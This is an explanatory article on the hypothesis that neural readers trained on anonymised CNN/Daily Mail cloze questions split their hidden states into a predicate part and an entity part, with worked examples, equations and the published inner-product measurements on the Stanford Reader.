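# Do neural reading-comprehension models encode predicates applied to entities in their hidden states?

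## Cloze questions, anonymous entities and two kinds of neural reader

In machine reading comprehension, a system answers questions about a given passage. A neural reader is a neural network that learns this task from examples. Several research groups built neural readers for news articles in 2015 and 2016. These readers all compute a hidden state for each word of the passage, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the word and its context. The numbers result from training, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, argued that the hidden states still acquire a logical form. On their account, a hidden state represents an atomic formula Φ[c], the simplest kind of statement in logic, which attributes a predicate Φ to the individual named c. For example, the predicate might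 be "received applause" and the individual a person in the news.

The argument depends heavily on an unusual feature of the training articles, in which a meaningless code replaced every name. This allowed Wang and colleagues to treat the names as logical symbols.

### Questions with a blank, names without meaning

A cloze question is a sentence with a word or name deleted, which the reader fills in using a passage. In Wang and colleagues' example, the passage contains "entity52 gave entity24 a rousing applause" and the question is "X received a rounding [sic] applause from entity52". The answer is entity24. Both entities are close to the word "applause", so proximity alone doesn't identify the answer. A reader has to connect giving with receiving and keep track of which entity gave and which received.

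*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large collections of such questions. Earlier collections held only hundreds of examples, too few to train a neural network. Hermann and colleagues noticed that CNN and the Daily Mail print a few bullet points with each online article, and that these points paraphrase the article instead of copying sentences from it. They deleted one entity at a time from each bullet point to make cloze questions with known answers, so nobody had to write questions by hand. This produced 380,298 training questions from about 93,000 CNN articles and 879,450 from about 220,000 Daily Mail articles. The average training passage has about 760 words for CNN and about 810 for the Daily Mail, and mentions about 26 different entities, each a possible answer.

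In their original form, many of these questions could have been answered without reading the article. One Daily Mail headline reads "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", and a program that only models which words tend to follow which in the Daily Mail will fill in "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore ran software over each article to find which phrases refer to the same entity (the problem of coreference), replaced the entity's mentions with a marker such as "ent212", and reshuffled the markers every time a question was loaded. In one of their examples, the original question is which producer will not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, and anyone who followed the news that spring could answer it from memory. After the replacement, the question reads "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and a reader needs the article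 to find that the answer is ent193.

The shuffling matters more than the replacement. If Clarkson were ent212 in every article, the code would just be a new name for him, and a network could learn over thousands of articles that ent212 presents a television programme. With shuffling, Clarkson is ent212 on one presentation of the article and some other number on the next, while ent212 is a city or a football club elsewhere. The network therefore can't learn lasting facts about ent212, only that it differs from ent213. Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), who reshuffled the assignment for every batch of 32 questions in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, call these "semantically meaningless labels". Such a label, or entity identifier, behaves much like a constant symbol in logic, which picks out an individual and conveys nothing else about it.

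This holds only where the shuffling is random. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, also tried numbering the entities in order of first appearance, which gives each identifier a little information about how early its entity first appears. Training converged faster, and accuracy on the CNN test questions rose from 72.7% to 73.6%. Wang and colleagues used random reshuffling when they anonymised data for their own training runs.

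Anonymisation also adds information to the text. The software gives the same identifier to every mention it traces to one entity, so the passage shows where each entity occurs, and the reader need not work out that "Clarkson" and "Jeremy Clarkson" are the same man. Any mistakes the software makes are passed on to the reader. Chen and colleagues give the example of an article about a novel, where "the character" clearly refers to entity14 but is not marked. They checked 100 CNN questions by hand and judged that 8 were spoiled by such mistakes and another 17 were too ambiguous or too hard for a human to answer confidently, which limits accuracy in practice to roughly 75%. Of the remaining 75 questions, 13 repeated the passage's wording around the blank, 41 paraphrased a single sentence, 19 gave partial clues, and only 2 required combining several sentences.

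If one sentence usually settles the answer, as that last figure suggests, then a reader can do well by representing single statements about single entities, which is what an atomic formula expresses. A network needed to learn little beyond this to answer the CNN questions, so success on them is no evidence that it can chain statements together.

The research group behind the predication paper had meanwhile built its own dataset on different principles. *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) takes each question from one newswire article and the passage from another. The group deleted a person's name from the opening sentence of the question article, then searched for an independent article, published within two weeks, that mentioned the same person and shared much of the sentence's content. They discarded passages worded too much like the question. The dataset does not anonymize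 names, and the candidate answers are two to five people who appear in the passage.

In one of their examples, the blank stands for a player whom the manager of Tottenham, a football club, may let go if "the Bulgaria striker" says he is unhappy there. The choices are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. The passage reports that talk of a move had affected Berbatov's performances, which is enough for a careful reader to choose him. But a system that had learned elsewhere that Berbatov is Bulgarian could reach the same answer without the passage. Anonymisation is meant to prevent this.

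Who-did-What removes other shortcuts. Onishi and colleagues delete the whole noun phrase around a name, so all of "Apple founder Steve Jobs" disappears. The Clarkson question, by contrast, keeps the word "producer" in front of the blank, and the article has "producer ent193", so matching that one word gives a strong clue to the answer. They also removed questions that simple rules could answer, discarding 49.9% of the total. Before this filter, picking the first person mentioned was right 60% of the time, and picking the most frequent person 61%. Afterwards, the two rules scored 32% and 33%, about as well as guessing. The final dataset has a training set of 127,786 questions, a larger one of 185,978 with lighter filtering, and 10,000 questions each for validation and testing.

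### From words to hidden states

A neural network works on numbers, so it represents each word in the vocabulary with a word embedding, a vector of numbers adjusted during training. Two vectors of equal length can be compared by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The inner product is large when the vectors point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. The readers convert a set of these scores into shares that sum to 1 using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The highest scores receive most of the weight. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

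A word's embedding is the same wherever the word occurs. A recurrent network adds context by processing the text one word at a time and combining each word's embedding with a vector carried over from the previous word. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old vector is kept at each step, so that information can persist across many words. A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs, one running from left to right and the other from right to left. Concatenating their outputs at position t gives the hidden state h_t, which can therefore draw on everything before and after the word. Some readers instead use the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a variant that serves the same function with less computation.

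The adjustable numbers in these components start out more or less random. Each training step runs the network on a batch of questions, measures the probability it gave to the right answers, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability.

### The Stanford Reader

The reader on which Wang and colleagues made their measurements is the Stanford Reader, the network that Chen and colleagues built for their study of the CNN questions. It begins by encoding. One bidirectional network runs over the passage and produces a hidden state h_t for every position; a second runs over the question and yields a single vector h_q, formed by joining the final output of the left-to-right pass to the final output of the right-to-left pass. (Wang and colleagues describe both networks as LSTMs. Chen and colleagues used GRUs, which performed similarly.)

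Next the reader compares the question with every position in the passage:

α_t = softmax(h_t · W h_q)

The softmax runs over all positions t, so the attention weights α_t sum to 1. W is a learned matrix that makes the comparison "bilinear". A plain inner product would compare each entry of h_t only with the matching entry of h_q, whereas W lets any entry of one interact with any entry of the other. In the applause example, a well-trained reader should give most of the weight to the position of entity24, where the context is about being applauded by entity52.

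The reader then blends the hidden states into one vector for the passage, each in proportion to its attention weight:

o = Σ_t α_t h_t

Finally, it scores the candidates using a learned output embedding e_o(a) for each entity identifier a, which is separate from the identifier's input embedding. The answer is the candidate in the passage with the largest e_o(a) · o. The CNN data has roughly 550 identifiers, so the model must learn roughly 550 output embeddings.

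Chen and colleagues based this design on the Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues, which they simplified. The older network computed attention with an additional non-linear layer, and it passed o and the question vector through another such layer before choosing an answer. Only the change to bilinear attention seemed to affect accuracy, but removing the last layer is more useful for interpretation. The model now chooses an answer using only an inner product with the passage vector o. Whatever identifies entity24 as the answer must therefore already be present in o, in a form that an inner product can pick out. Since o is only a weighted sum of hidden states, that information must have been present in the hidden states too.

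### The Attention Sum Reader

Kadlec and colleagues took a shorter route. Their Attention Sum Reader encodes the passage and the question in much the same way, with GRUs, and computes attention with a plain inner product, α_t = softmax(h_t · h_q). It forms no passage vector and has no output embeddings. Instead it uses the reference set R(a,p), the positions in passage p at which candidate a is mentioned, and adds up the attention that falls there:

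P(a) = Σ_{t ∈ R(a,p)} α_t

If entity24 occurs twice and its two positions receive weights of 0.5 and 0.2, its score is 0.7. The hidden states help determine the attention weights but have no further role in choosing the answer.

Kadlec and colleagues argued against blending because the blended vector can lie closest to a wrong answer. Suppose a passage reports a UFO above the city in January and again in March, and the question is when an observer spotted one. If attention divides equally between the two months, the blended vector lies halfway between "January" and "March", and the nearest word may well be "February". Adding up attention by candidate can only return January or March. This objection is sound for ordinary words but much weaker for anonymised text, where no entity lies between two others in meaning. Summation, however, is biased towards candidates that are mentioned often. In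 one error that Kadlec and colleagues show, the correct entity occurred three times, but the model's answer was an entity that occurred seven times, mostly near a word from the question.

Wang and colleagues call networks of the first design aggregation readers and networks of the second design explicit reference readers. Memory Networks and the Attentive Reader are also aggregation readers. The explicit reference readers include the Gated-Attention Reader, from *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (2016), and the Attention-over-Attention Reader, from *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016).

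### What the aggregation reader has to learn for itself

An explicit reference reader gets R(a,p) from a few lines of ordinary code that look up where "entity24" occurs. The Stanford Reader has no such list. It embeds the identifier like any other token, passes the embedding through a recurrent network that mixes it with its neighbours, and includes the result in a sum over the whole passage. It must then use a different vector, e_o(entity24), to recover the identifier from that sum. Yet on the CNN test questions, Chen and colleagues measured 72.7% accuracy for the Stanford Reader, averaged over five training runs, while Kadlec and colleagues measured 69.5% for their best single Attention Sum Reader. This three-point gap does not show that aggregation is the better method, because Chen and colleagues started from pre-trained word embeddings and used dropout, a technique against overfitting,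 and Kadlec and colleagues did neither. The Gated-Attention Reader, which also uses explicit reference, reached 74%. Lacking the list seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on anonymised text, though the Stanford Reader does much worse with real names.

A little algebra locates the puzzle. An inner product with a sum equals the sum of the inner products, so the Stanford Reader's score for a candidate can be rewritten:

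e_o(a) · o = Σ_t α_t (e_o(a) · h_t)

The Attention Sum Reader sums α_t over the positions where a is mentioned. The Stanford Reader sums α_t over all positions, with each term multiplied by e_o(a) · h_t. For the two readers to choose answers in the same way, this product must be large where a is mentioned and close to zero everywhere else, but nothing in the Stanford Reader's architecture ensures this. Wang and colleagues proposed that training produces this pattern by dividing each hidden state into a part for the predicate and a part for the entity.

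These networks are long out of date as question-answering systems. *NewsQA* (2016) already reported that the best of them did nearly as well as humans on the CNN and Daily Mail questions, which left little room for improvement there. By the end of the decade the field had moved to transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. Onishi himself built a transformer-based reader in his doctoral thesis, *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020), which also restates the predication result.

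Neural readers trained on shuffled entity identifiers remain a clean test case because an experimenter knows where their information about an entity comes from. When a large language model processes a sentence about Jeremy Clarkson, its hidden states may reflect what the sentence states about him or what the model learned about him in training, and separating the two takes effort. These readers have nothing stored about entity212, so any property their hidden states attach to that identifier must come from the passage. The experimenter can also see exactly where the identifier occurs in the passage.

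## The claim that a hidden state has a predicate part and an entity part

In the simplest version of the hypothesis that Wang and colleagues proposed, each hidden state of the Stanford Reader consists of two shorter vectors placed end to end, one for the predicate and one for the entity:

h_t = [s(Φ_t), s(c_t)]

Here c_t is the entity that the passage describes at position t, and Φ_t is the property the passage attributes to that entity. s(·) is the vector that the network learns to use for a property or an entity, which isn't known in advance. In logical notation, the content of such a hidden state is Φ_t[c_t].

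The hypothesis gives a matching form to the reader's other vectors. A cloze question is a statement with a gap, Ψ[x], and the task is to find an entity c for which the passage implies Ψ[c]. The question vector should therefore contain a predicate and no entity, and the output embedding of a candidate should contain an entity and no predicate:

h_q = [s(Ψ), 0]

e_o(c) = [0, s(c)]

Each 0 is a block of zeros that fills the unused part.

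### What the reader would compute

To see what follows, leave out the softmax and the matrix W for a moment, so that the attention on position t is simply h_t · h_q. The score of candidate c is then Σ_t (h_t · h_q)(h_t · e_o(c)). The inner product of two joined vectors is the sum of the inner products of their parts, and any part multiplied by a block of zeros contributes nothing. So h_t · h_q reduces to s(Φ_t) · s(Ψ), h_t · e_o(c) reduces to s(c_t) · s(c), and the score becomes

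score(c) = Σ_t (s(Φ_t) · s(Ψ)) (s(c_t) · s(c))

The predicate factor, s(Φ_t) · s(Ψ), measures how far the property at position t implies the property in the question, regardless of which entity has it. The entity factor, s(c_t) · s(c), limits the sum to positions that concern candidate c. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a position adds to the score of c only if it concerns c and its property implies the one in the question.

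The applause example fits into four dimensions. The first two stand for "received applause" and "gave applause", and the last two stand for entity24 and entity52. In the passage "entity52 gave entity24 a rousing applause", each entity has its own hidden state, and for simplicity the four ordinary words get vectors of zeros. If we ignore the words "from entity52" for now, the question has only the property "received applause". The middle column of the table lists these vectors.

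| Vector | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| h_t at entity24 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.41, 0) |
| h_t at entity52 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1.41) |
| h_q | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) |
| e_o(entity24) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) |
| e_o(entity52) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, −0.71, 0, 0.71) |

The question vector has an inner product of 1 with the hidden state at entity24 and 0 with the one at entity52. Entity24 therefore scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and entity52 scores 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. With the softmax restored and applied only to the two entity positions, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The passage vector o is then (0.73, 0.27, 0.73, 0.27), and entity24 scores 0.73 to entity52's 0.27. Entity24 is still the answer, but by a smaller margin.

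The reader can answer only because it compares the question with each hidden state before adding the states up, while each property is still attached to its entity. If it instead added the two hidden states first, with equal weights, it would get (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same vector it would get if entity24 had applauded entity52, so the sum would not show who did what. On this hypothesis, binding (the representation of which property belongs to which entity) consists in the property and the entity sharing a position.

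### Why the parts need not be blocks of coordinates

Nothing so far requires the network to keep predicates in one block of coordinates and entities in another. If we rotate the first and third axes of the example together by 45 degrees, and the second and fourth likewise, a vector (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) becomes (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄) divided by √2. The right-hand column of the table shows the results. The rotation preserves every inner product, so the scores, the attention weights and the answer do not change. For example, the inner product of the question vector with the hidden state at entity24 is still 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, and its inner product with e_o(entity24) is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

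However, the hidden state at entity24 now has a single non-zero entry, so inspecting it coordinate by coordinate would show no sign of two parts. The attention and answer steps use only inner products, and W can be rotated to match, so these steps do not make training favor separate coordinates for the predicate and the entity.

For this reason, Onishi, restating the hypothesis in his thesis, expresses it in terms of subspaces:

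H = S ⊕ E

H is the space of all hidden states, S is a subspace of "statement vectors", and E is a subspace of "entity pointers". The symbol ⊕ (direct sum) means that every vector in H can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector from S and a vector from E. Onishi also requires S and E to be orthogonal, meaning that every vector in S has an inner product of zero with every vector in E. In the rotated example, S contains the vectors whose last two entries repeat the first two, and E contains the vectors whose last two entries are the first two with their signs reversed. The hidden state (0, 0, 1.41, 0) splits into (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) from S and (−0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) from E.

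Any vector space can be written as the direct sum of any of its subspaces and a complement, so little follows from the equation H = S ⊕ E alone. The empirical claim is that the reader's output embeddings lie in E, its question vectors lie in S, and the E part of a hidden state identifies the entity at that position.

### When one property implies another

The predicate factor should be large when Φ_t implies Ψ, but an inner product is symmetric and implication is not. This matters in an example from Hermann and colleagues, where the article reports that a sailor was killed in a parachute accident and the question is about a "deceased sailor". Anyone who was killed is deceased, but a deceased person may have died of natural causes.

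Onishi tentatively suggests a rule that restores the direction:

Φ[x] implies Ψ[x] if and only if Φ · Ψ ≥ ‖Ψ‖₁

The right-hand side, ‖Ψ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Ψ. The rule is exact when each dimension stands for a simple property and every entry is 0 or 1. In that case, the 1s in Ψ mark the properties that the question requires, the 1s in Φ mark the properties that the passage supports, and ‖Ψ‖₁ is the number of required properties.

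Let the first dimension mean "is dead" and the second "died by accident or violence", so "killed" is (1, 1) and "deceased" is (1, 0). If the passage has "killed" and the question has "deceased", the inner product is 1 and the threshold is 1, so the implication holds. If the passage has "deceased" and the question has "killed", the inner product is still 1 but the threshold is 2, so the implication fails.

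The rule can fail when entries are not limited to 0 and 1. A hidden state of (2, 0), which encodes the death strongly but nothing about its cause, reaches the threshold of 2 for "killed". The Stanford Reader also never applies a threshold. Its softmax only compares positions, so the best match in the passage gets the most weight even if no statement there implies the question. Leaving out the threshold does not change how positions rank against one question, since the threshold would be the same for all of them. But without it, a correct answer shows at most that the right position matched best, not that the network represents implication. The rule is an interpretation of the inner product, and the predictions that Wang and colleagues tested do not depend on it.

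### Two predictions

S and E are unknown, so experimenters have to test the hypothesis by checking what it implies about vectors they can extract from a trained model.

Take the inner product of an output embedding with a hidden state. The output embedding has no predicate part, so only the entity parts contribute. They should match if candidate a occurs at position t and be orthogonal otherwise. For some fixed positive number k,

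e_o(a) · h_t = k if t ∈ R(a,p), and 0 otherwise

Onishi infers from the anonymisation that k is the same for every identifier, which the two-part form alone does not guarantee. If the product were larger for entity24 than for entity52, the reader would be biased towards whichever person was labelled entity24. Because the identifiers are randomly reshuffled, this bias could only reduce the reader's accuracy.

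This prediction, Onishi's Corollary A, accounts for the similarity between the two kinds of reader. Substituting it into the Stanford Reader's score removes every position where a does not occur and leaves the same factor k on the rest:

e_o(a) · o = Σ_t α_t (e_o(a) · h_t) = k Σ_{t ∈ R(a,p)} α_t

Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change which is largest. The Stanford Reader therefore chooses the candidate whose mentions receive the most attention in total, which is the rule built into the Attention Sum Reader. Chen and colleagues had suspected something similar, that it was enough for the model to return the entity that received the most attention. Two separately trained readers can still give different answers, because they learn different attention weights.

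The size of k affects the probabilities but not which answer the reader chooses. The Attention Sum Reader uses the attention total directly as a probability, while the Stanford Reader applies another softmax to k times that total. Suppose a passage has 26 candidates, about the average for CNN, and all the attention falls on the right one. The right answer then gets a probability of e/(e + 25), or about 0.10, if k = 1, and more than 0.99 if k = 10. Since training rewards high probabilities for right answers, k should end up well above 1, and measurements on the trained reader confirm this.

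In the applause sentence, the word "applause" also concerns entity24, so if hidden states represent statements about entities, the one at "applause" could reasonably contain a pointer to entity24. The prediction is stricter and requires an inner product of 0 there, because R(a,p) contains only the positions where the identifier itself occurs. The entity part therefore has to be blank at ordinary words, which make up most of the passage. Some leakage to neighbouring words would be unsurprising, since a recurrent network passes information from one word to the next.

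More importantly, the prediction concerns only the entity part. A model would satisfy it perfectly if each hidden state contained a copy of the identifier at that position, whatever the remaining dimensions contained.

The other prediction, Corollary B, involves the question. Since h_q should lie in S and e_o(a) in E,

h_q · e_o(a) = 0

Onishi prefers to write this as h_q · (h_t + e_o(a)) = h_q · h_t, meaning that adding an entity's vector to a hidden state does not change how well the state matches the question. The attention should depend on what the passage states, not on whom it is about. He does not expect h_q · e_o(a) to be exactly zero in a trained network, and this form shows that a small deviation should be compared with the ordinary size of h_q · h_t.

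The matrix W, left out so far, makes this test less direct than it appears. The Stanford Reader computes attention from h_t · W h_q, so W h_q has to lie in S, but h_q could lie anywhere. Training could leave h_q orthogonal to every output embedding while W mapped part of it into E. The attention would then favour some identifiers over others even though Corollary B held. W could also remove an entity component that h_q contains. The product e_o(a) · W h_q bears directly on the attention. The Attention Sum Reader has no W, but the test can't be applied to it because it has no output embeddings.

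### Fitting 550 identifiers into a small space

Taken literally, Corollary A is impossible for the network that Chen and colleagues built. It requires the inner product of e_o(a) with the entity vector s(a) to be k, and its inner product with every other identifier's entity vector to be 0. No s(a) can then be a weighted sum of the others, because its inner product with e_o(a) would be 0. Roughly 550 identifiers would therefore need at least as many dimensions. Chen and colleagues give a hidden size of 128 for their CNN model, and even if that counts only one of the two reading directions, the joined vector has only 256 entries.

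The space also has to hold the predicates. If the 550 output embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, they would span all 128 or 256 dimensions, so E would be all of H, leaving nothing for S. The hypothesis therefore requires the output embeddings to lie in a much smaller subspace and still be distinguishable from one another.

This becomes possible if the inner products can be small instead of zero. Onishi describes a two-sparse code, in which each identifier's vector has exactly two non-zero entries, each +1 or −1. There are d(d − 1)/2 ways to choose the two positions and four ways to choose the signs, so d dimensions give 2d(d − 1) vectors. About 550 identifiers would therefore need 18 dimensions, which give 612 vectors, since 17 give only 544. In a 128-dimensional space, that would leave 110 dimensions for predicates.

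Each vector in this code has an inner product of 2 with itself. Of the 611 others in the 18-dimensional version, 482 give 0, 64 give 1, 64 give −1, and the vector with both signs reversed gives −2. An identifier is therefore always its own best match, but 64 others have an inner product half as large.

Whether this causes errors depends on how concentrated the attention is. Suppose the correct entity has the code (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and receives 0.4 of the attention, while (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) receive 0.3 each. The correct entity scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each of the others scores 2 × 0.3 from its own attention and 0.3 from its overlap with the other, for a total of 0.9, so the reader gets the question wrong. If the correct entity had 0.8 of the attention and the others 0.1 each, it would win by 1.6 to 0.3. Approximate orthogonality is good enough when most of the attention is on one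 entity, but an explicit reference reader has a slight advantage when the attention is more spread out.

Onishi found that two-sparse vectors worked "reasonably well" as fixed, untrained codes for the identifiers, but he gives no figures. The code shows that a small entity subspace is possible, but it is not evidence that the Stanford Reader learned one.

### From reshuffling to predication

The 2016 version of the paper framed the hypothesis in terms of emergent "logical structure" and based the argument on the reshuffling of identifiers. The 2017 version, which won the best paper award at a workshop on representation learning, emphasizes predication.

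The reshuffling argument is the safer of the two, and it gives a good reason to expect something like E. Swapping entity24 and entity52 throughout a passage and its question swaps them in the correct answer and changes nothing else. A reader that had to learn what receiving applause means separately for each of the 550 identifiers would waste most of its training data. A reader that kept identifiers in their own subspace could learn it once and apply it to all of them.

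But exchanging identifiers constrains the answers directly and the hidden states only indirectly. The Attention Sum Reader meets the same requirement, and as Onishi points out, its hidden states don't need to contain a pointer to the entity, because the list of positions supplies one. The argument also doesn't show what the rest of the vector contains. The predication claim is stronger because it requires the rest of the vector to represent a property that the passage attributes to that entity.

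S might instead hold a record of the nearby words. Hermann and colleagues tested a simple program that aligns the question's blank with each mention of each entity, then adds up the distances between the question's words and their nearest matches in the passage. It answered 50.9% of the CNN test questions correctly without representing who did what to whom. A record of nearby words would satisfy both corollaries as well as a predicate would, if it were independent of the identifier. Distinguishing the two requires passages in which two entities have the same neighbouring words but different roles, as in the applause sentence.

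### Questions that name a second entity

The full applause question, "X received a rousing applause from entity52", raises a difficulty for the hypothesis. The supposed predicate Ψ contains an identifier, entity52, but under the hypothesis h_q has only zeros in the part reserved for identifiers.

Such a question can be written as Ψ[x]. In logic, "x received applause from y" is a two-place relation, and fixing y as entity52 turns it into a one-place predicate, "received applause from entity52", which is true or false of each x. But the vector s(Ψ) then has to differ between "received applause from entity52" and "received applause from entity31".

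The four-dimensional example avoided this by dropping the last two words of the question. The omission matters if the passage also contains the sentence "entity31 gave entity70 a rousing applause". Entity24 and entity70 then both received applause, so both have the predicate vector (1, 0) and match the question equally well. To separate them, S needs more dimensions to represent who else was involved. If one means "entity52 was involved" and another "entity31 was involved", then entity24 has (1, 0, 1, 0), entity70 has (1, 0, 0, 1) and the question has (1, 0, 1, 0). Entity24 now has a match score of 2 and entity70 a score of 1, so the reader correctly chooses entity24.

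It does so, however, by storing identifiers in S. Since S is orthogonal to E, the reader needs a second set of codes for the same 550 identifiers, one for the entity that a statement is about and one for the other party. Even that is not enough. Suppose the second sentence adds that entity70 then thanked entity52. The predicate vector of entity70 becomes (1, 0, 1, 1), which matches the question as well as entity24 does, because nothing in it records that entity52 was involved in the thanking and not in the applause. The reader would need a separate direction for "applauded by entity52". With 100 relations and 550 identifiers, there are 55,000 such combinations, which fit only if the code is again approximate. (Tensor products are a systematic way to build such combinations.)

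The folding also makes the fact a property of one participant at a time. The property is "was applauded by entity52" at the position of entity24, and "applauded entity24" at the position of entity52. In logic, the relation with both its arguments is a single atomic formula, but the network would have to represent it twice, with a different predicate each time.

Many questions clearly apply a one-place predicate to the missing entity, such as "tuesday is X's 75th birthday", an example from Hermann and colleagues. But another of their examples, "X and ent7 have a son, ent42", names two other entities. Without those identifiers, only the property of having a son with someone remains. Hermann and colleagues also built a symbolic system that kept both participants by extracting triples (e₁, V, e₂) of an entity, a verb and another entity. It answered only 40.2% of the CNN test questions correctly,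 but they attribute this partly to relations that the parser missed, so the result does not show that the second participant is unimportant.

Knowing which identifiers appear in the question also helps in a cruder way, because a bullet point rarely mentions the same entity twice. The most frequent entity in the passage was the right answer to 33.2% of the CNN test questions, and excluding entities already named in the question raised this to 39.3%. For the Daily Mail, the same exclusion raised it from 25.5% to 32.8%. A neural reader could use this by giving W h_q a negative component along the entity vectors of the named entities, which would reduce the attention on their mentions. If h_q itself had such a component, Corollary B would fail for one or two of the 26 or so candidates in a passage, which would barely change an average over all of them. Measuring h_q · e_o(a) separately for identifiers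 in the question would be more informative.

Still, CNN questions may seldom require a reader to represent relations fully. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on hand-designed features and removed them one at a time. Accuracy on the CNN development set fell from 67.1% to 67.0% without the feature for whether a candidate appears in the question, and to 66.0% without the feature for whether the candidate shares a sentence with another entity or a verb from the question. The classifier was not a neural network, and its other features overlap with these two, but the small losses suggest that a reader could treat most questions as one-place predicates and do nearly as well.

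How much this weakens the claim depends on whether S may contain information about identifiers. If it may not, the reader can distinguish entity24 from entity70 in the longer passage only by luck or by some cue such as word order, and any reader that reliably distinguishes them is a counterexample. If S may contain identifiers in a second code, the hypothesis can still hold, but S is no longer a space of meanings free of arbitrary labels. Reshuffling the identifiers would then change the predicate part as well as the entity part, and Corollary B would show only that the question's identifiers are not stored in the directions that the output embeddings use. The defensible version of the claim is that E records which identifier occurs at a position and S records what the context contributes, including other identifiers where necessary.

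Onishi next used WikiHop, a dataset built from Wikipedia, for which the stricter reading could hardly work. Every WikiHop question consists of a relation and a named entity, such as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, and cannot be stated without the entity. In this example, one paragraph places the gardens in Mumbai and another places Mumbai in India. The sum over positions cannot chain the two statements, because each term compares the question with a single hidden state. The network would have to combine the paragraphs beforehand, so that the hidden state at "India" already contained the property of being the country where the gardens are. For this task Onishi used an explicit reference design, in which hidden states do not need an entity part.

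## Inner-product measurements on the Stanford Reader

*Emergent Logical Structure in Vector Representations of Neural Readers* (Wang, Onishi and colleagues, 2016), the first version of the predication paper, reports inner products between the vectors of a Stanford Reader trained on the CNN questions. Training stopped when accuracy began to fall on the development set, 3,924 questions held back for this purpose, and the paper repeats every measurement on the 3,198 test questions.

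| Quantity | Development mean | Development variance | Test mean | Test variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_o(a) · h_t where a is mentioned | 10.66 | 2.26 | 10.70 | 2.45 |
| e_o(a) · h_t at every other position | −0.57 | 1.59 | −0.58 | 1.65 |
| Cosine of h_q and h_t at entity mentions | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Cosine of h_q and e_o(a) | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical deviation.

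The averages cover every question, every candidate answer and every position in the passage. The development set has 103,909 question-candidate pairs, or about 26 candidates per question. It has 222,001 entity mentions, about 57 per passage, so each candidate occurs a little more than twice on average. The −0.57 is the average over the remaining 93,072,682 combinations of a candidate and a position.

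The predicted inner product was a positive constant k at mentions of a and zero everywhere else. The measured means are 10.66 at mentions and −0.57 elsewhere. The gap of 11.23 is more than seven standard deviations of the values at mentions, so the two groups can overlap very little. In the published version, Wang and colleagues also measured the product one word before or after a mention of a, where it averages 2.32. That is 2.89 above the background, roughly a quarter of the rise at the mention, so some information about the identifier leaks to neighbouring words.

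The test set gives almost the same figures, so the pattern doesn't come from memorised passages. The table has one value per entry and no spread across training runs, so we can't tell whether a second reader trained from different random starting values would show the same pattern. The sample sizes also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because CNN prints three to five bullet points with a typical article, and so several questions often share a passage. No replication appears to have been published, and Onishi uses the same statistics in his thesis.

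### A readout that the reader already had

Wang and colleagues looked for information in the hidden states using the output embeddings, which the reader had already learned in order to choose its answers. The product e_o(a) · h_t, multiplied by the attention on position t, is one term of the reader's score for a. A large product at mentions of a therefore means that the identifier is present in a form that the reader's answers depend on. The usual method, training a separate classifier on the hidden states, may find information that the network never uses.

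The training objective makes part of the result less surprising. Training raises the score of the right answer, so it directly increases e_o(a) · h_t wherever the attention falls on a mention of that answer. A reader that gets most questions right is therefore unlikely to have small products there.

But for any one question, most of the 57 or so mentions receive little attention, and the inner products are large at those mentions too. The Stanford Reader encodes the passage and the question separately, so h_t can't depend on which entity the question is about, and the encoding has to allow any mention to be the answer. The small spread around 10.66 suggests that the network does this quite uniformly, and that this is a general property of how it encodes passages.

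### From the measured constants to an answer

Write A(a) for the total attention on mentions of a. If every product equalled its average, the reader's score for a would be

e_o(a) · o ≈ 10.66 A(a) − 0.57 (1 − A(a)) = 11.23 A(a) − 0.57

Suppose half of the attention falls on mentions of a, 0.3 on mentions of b, and 0.2 on ordinary words. Then a scores 0.5 × 10.66 − 0.5 × 0.57, or about 5.05, and b scores 0.3 × 10.66 − 0.7 × 0.57, or about 2.80. The Stanford Reader answers a, as the Attention Sum Reader would with the same attention weights. Having a background of −0.57 instead of zero doesn't change the ranking, because each candidate's score equals 11.23 times its share of the attention, minus the same 0.57.

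The two readers choose the same answer here but assign it quite different probabilities. The Attention Sum Reader would assign 0.5 to a and 0.3 to b. The Stanford Reader applies a softmax to the scores, and with 24 other candidates at −0.57 each, it assigns about 0.84 to a and 0.09 to b. The ratio of a's probability to b's is therefore more than 9, compared with about 1.7 for the Attention Sum Reader.

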